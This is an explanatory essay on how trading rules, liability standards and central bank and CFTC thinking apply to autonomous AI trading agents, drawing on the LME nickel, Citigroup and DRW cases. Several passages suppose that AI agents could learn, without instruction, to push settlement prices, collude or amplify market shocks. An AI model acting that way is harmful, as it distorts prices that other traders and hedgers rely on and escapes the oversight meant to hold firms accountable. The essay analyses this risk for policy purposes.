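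The exchange argued that the market had become disorderly and that prices no longer reflected the physical metal. It would have had to demand $19.75 billion in margin at those prices, and it expected that several clearing members could not pay. The cancellation also rescued the shorts at the expense of everyone who had sold to them that morning.

The hedge fund Elliott sued the LME for $456 million, and Jane Street sued it for about $15 million. The High Court rejected their claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in October 2024. The LME's rules allowed it to cancel trades when it considered this appropriate, and the courts held that it did not have to consult the traders first. But in March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's market regulator, fined the exchange £9.2 million for how it had handled the morning. Junior staff on the early shift had suspended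 the price bands, a control that would have slowed the rise.

An agent that had read the whole rulebook would have known that the exchange could cancel trades, but not when it would do so. Suppose a program had bought 100 tonnes elsewhere at $70,000 a tonne and sold 100 tonnes on the LME at $80,000. It would have recorded a guaranteed profit of $1 million. Once the LME cancelled the sale, the program would have owned 100 tonnes with no hedge, and a fall in the price to $48,000 would have cost it $2.2 million. With these figures, the trade is worth making only if the chance of cancellation is below about 31%.

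Past trading data are a poor guide to that chance, because exchanges cancel trades very rarely and do so when prices and apparent profits are most extreme. JELLY traders on Hyperliquid and buyers of "Yes" on Strategy's bitcoin sale faced the same uncertainty. Giving the agent a better copy of the rules does not remove the risk, but a firm can limit how much it has at stake on any one venue and treat a profit from an extreme price as provisional until the venue has confirmed the trades.

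### What the law already requires

In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule covers brokers that send orders to share and options markets. A broker must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or if its price or size looks like an error. The broker must control these checks directly, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million.

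The CFTC regulates futures, and its rules are looser. In 2015 it proposed detailed requirements for automated trading, including access to firms' source code. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted general principles that make each exchange responsible for preventing disruption and for checking electronic orders before they are executed. Brokers that clear futures must also screen orders against limits on size and position.

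The European Union's rules, in force since 2018 and copied into British law when the UK left, are the most detailed. A firm must test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially changing it, and must at first limit the number of instruments, orders and venues it uses. The firm must have price collars, maximum order sizes and a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds, and it must review all its algorithms every year.

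A program could satisfy these rules and still mishandle a settlement. The required stress test uses twice the highest number of messages that the firm handled in the previous six months, which would not reveal that a program rejects negative prices. Firms must test mainly when their software or the venue's systems change, but an exchange can change a settlement formula without changing either. The rules are also written for programs that stay the same from one approved version to the next, so it is unclear how they apply to an agent that keeps learning and changes a little every day.

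Controls also fail when people can dismiss them. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London office meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled. He had been able to override the pop-up warnings without reading them all. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. The algorithm had followed its instructions, so the case is a good argument for hard limits that neither a person nor an agent can override.

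### When nobody meant to move the price

An agent could stay within all of these limits and still push a settlement price. Laws against manipulation were developed with people in mind, and many depend on what a person intended. To prove price manipulation in American futures markets, the CFTC must normally show that the defendant could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the defendant caused the artificial price, and that the defendant specifically intended to cause it.

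With ordinary software, evidence of intent comes from what the person who ordered the program asked for. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used a program that placed large orders and cancelled them almost at once. At his 2015 trial, the first criminal trial for spoofing in the US, his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted orders that would act "like a decoy". The jury convicted Coscia. A firm that tells a learning agent only to maximise profit leaves no such evidence, even if the agent places the same kind of orders.

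Proving that a trader meant to influence a settlement price isn't always enough to establish manipulation. In 2011 the Chicago trading firm DRW placed more than a thousand bids for a thinly traded interest rate contract during its 15-minute settlement window, knowing that the exchange would use them to set the price. The CFTC called this manipulation, but in 2018 a federal judge ruled for DRW because the firm believed the contract was worth more than its settlement price, anyone could have accepted the bids, and the CFTC had not shown that the resulting price was artificial.

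Other standards require less than specific intent. The table applies them to a program that learned to push a settlement price without being instructed to.

| Standard | What the accuser must show | Is the firm liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | Somebody wanted an artificial price | Probably not |
| Recklessness | Somebody disregarded an obvious danger | Yes, if it skipped tests that it knew it needed |
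| Effect | The orders probably produced an abnormal price | Yes, unless it shows a legitimate reason for them |
| Strict responsibility | The program caused the loss | Yes, even after careful testing |

Since 2010, American law has prohibited trading on a futures exchange with intentional or reckless disregard for orderly execution during the closing period, which the CFTC generally takes to mean the period that determines the daily settlement price. Regulators in Europe and Britain can bring civil manipulation cases based on the effect of the trading alone. Their rules list buying or selling at the close as an example of manipulation if it is likely to mislead investors who rely on the closing price. A defendant can answer that the reasons were legitimate and the conduct was an accepted market practice.

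Legal scholars disagree about how far liability should extend. Yesha Yadav argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that none of the three standards of intent, negligence and strict liability suits algorithmic trading. Complex programs make unpredictable errors even at careful firms, and strict liability would punish firms for errors they could not have prevented, sometimes with bills larger than they could pay. Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) proposed that courts require less proof of intent when people supervise a system less or are less able to explain its decisions.

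Strict responsibility also deters less than it appears to. In the simple model, a trader with 1,000 contracts who buys 1,000 units takes $10,000 from the other side of the contracts and spends $5,000 on the purchases. If the firm must repay the $10,000 every time the agent pushes the price, it loses money. If a regulator notices only half the pushes, a smaller push is still profitable. Buying 500 units gains $5,000, costs $1,250 and leads to an average of $2,500 in repayments, for a profit of $1,250. At that detection rate, the firm would have to pay twice the harm for each detected push to remove the profit.

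Strict responsibility would also reach honest hedgers, since almost any large order moves the price. They might then trade less in the settlement window, when the market needs more orders. A recklessness standard avoids this problem and gives a firm something definite to do. The firm can show which tests it ran, including a rerun of the agent with no contracts. A firm that ran no tests would have difficulty claiming that the danger was not obvious.

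Regulators can avoid the question of intent by charging the firm with poor supervision, as the CFTC did with Interactive Brokers. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that their existing obligations apply whatever technology they use, including AI and technology they buy from others. A supervision charge usually carries a smaller penalty than a manipulation charge, but the evidence is much easier to find. It cannot be used against an individual who runs an agent from home on a platform that no regulator supervises, as many users of crypto and prediction markets probably do.

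### Hall's warnings and the CFTC's forum

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) considered two ways in which firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. He described "deep trading agents" that work partly on their own and that their owners only partly understand. According to Reuters (2024), he thought such agents could learn the value of "actively amplifying an external shock", and he told firms to avoid strategies that profit from instability. He also warned that heads of trading would answer for what went wrong. In practice, this settles who is responsible inside a firm, but not whether an offence has taken place.

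He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", a speech to a quantitative finance workshop published in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. The title recalls a problem in economics in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of orders that other traders rely on.

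Simulated agents have learned not to compete, and simple automated rules have amplified real price moves, but nobody has documented an AI agent learning either behavior in a real market.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and she doubted that firms could rely on a person to approve every action (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). When oil prices collapsed in April 2020, a person checking each order would have approved prices that were already out of date. In the speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she called for central banks to adapt quickly and cooperate across borders.

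In October Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, said that the pace of AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment, which considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. A limit on each firm does not address this, because 50 firms running the same model could each stay below 2% of the volume in a settlement window and together account for nearly all of it. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports an argument that markets need a mix of trading models so that agents do not all move in the same direction.

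The American discussion is at an earlier stage. The CFTC set up an Innovation Task Force in March 2026 and named its staff in April, with a remit that included AI and autonomous systems, crypto and prediction markets (CFTC, 2026). The agenda for the task force's first public forum, on 28 October, had two sessions, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). One was about how systems that the CFTC calls "Super Intelligence" might change trading, price discovery, risk management and oversight. The other was about agents that carry out transactions for market participants, and which CFTC requirements might apply. Most of the listed speakers came from trading, technology and crypto companies, and the agenda included no regulatory decision.

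*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests more specific controls. Authorities could require people to register wallets that agents control, cap the value those wallets can move, flag unusual transactions and prepare emergency powers to cut agents off. They could relax the controls later if the fears prove exaggerated. For a contract like Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin bet, a cap on each wallet would achieve little without registration, because an agent's owner could split an attempt to move the price among many wallets.

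### The case that existing rules are enough

People designed the trading in every documented case of manipulation at settlement, and several were held legally accountable even though they had used software, as in the Optiver case. Existing rules require many firms to have tests, limits and kill functions, and the failures at Knight and Citigroup came from poor compliance. New rules for AI agents could add costs without preventing such failures. They could also drive automated traders out of settlement windows, where a few more sellers would have made the price in the Sensex auction much harder to move.

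Officials have given this view some support. Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank also wrote to the committee in 2026 that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed such a risk. But it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and the Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

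Some in the industry think that delaying new AI models is the greater danger. Don Wilson, the founder of DRW, told the CFTC that letting AI laboratories release their newest models as soon as possible "reduces risk to the markets", according to John Lothian News. Better models might well find mispriced settlements and trade against them, which would narrow the gaps that manipulators exploit. But they might also manipulate settlements for profit. A trading firm like DRW gains from early access in either case.

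The existing rules are nearly enough for a regulated firm with one agent, provided that the firm's tests cover the settlement terms and its limits cover the settlement window. They are weaker where many firms rely on the same model, and weakest on platforms where the operator writes the settlement rule and can change the result, with no regulator checking the rule or the use of that power. Requiring firms to label orders from autonomous agents would at least let regulators count the agents. This requirement would not depend on anyone's view of how dangerous the agents might become, and European rules already require firms to identify the algorithm behind each order.
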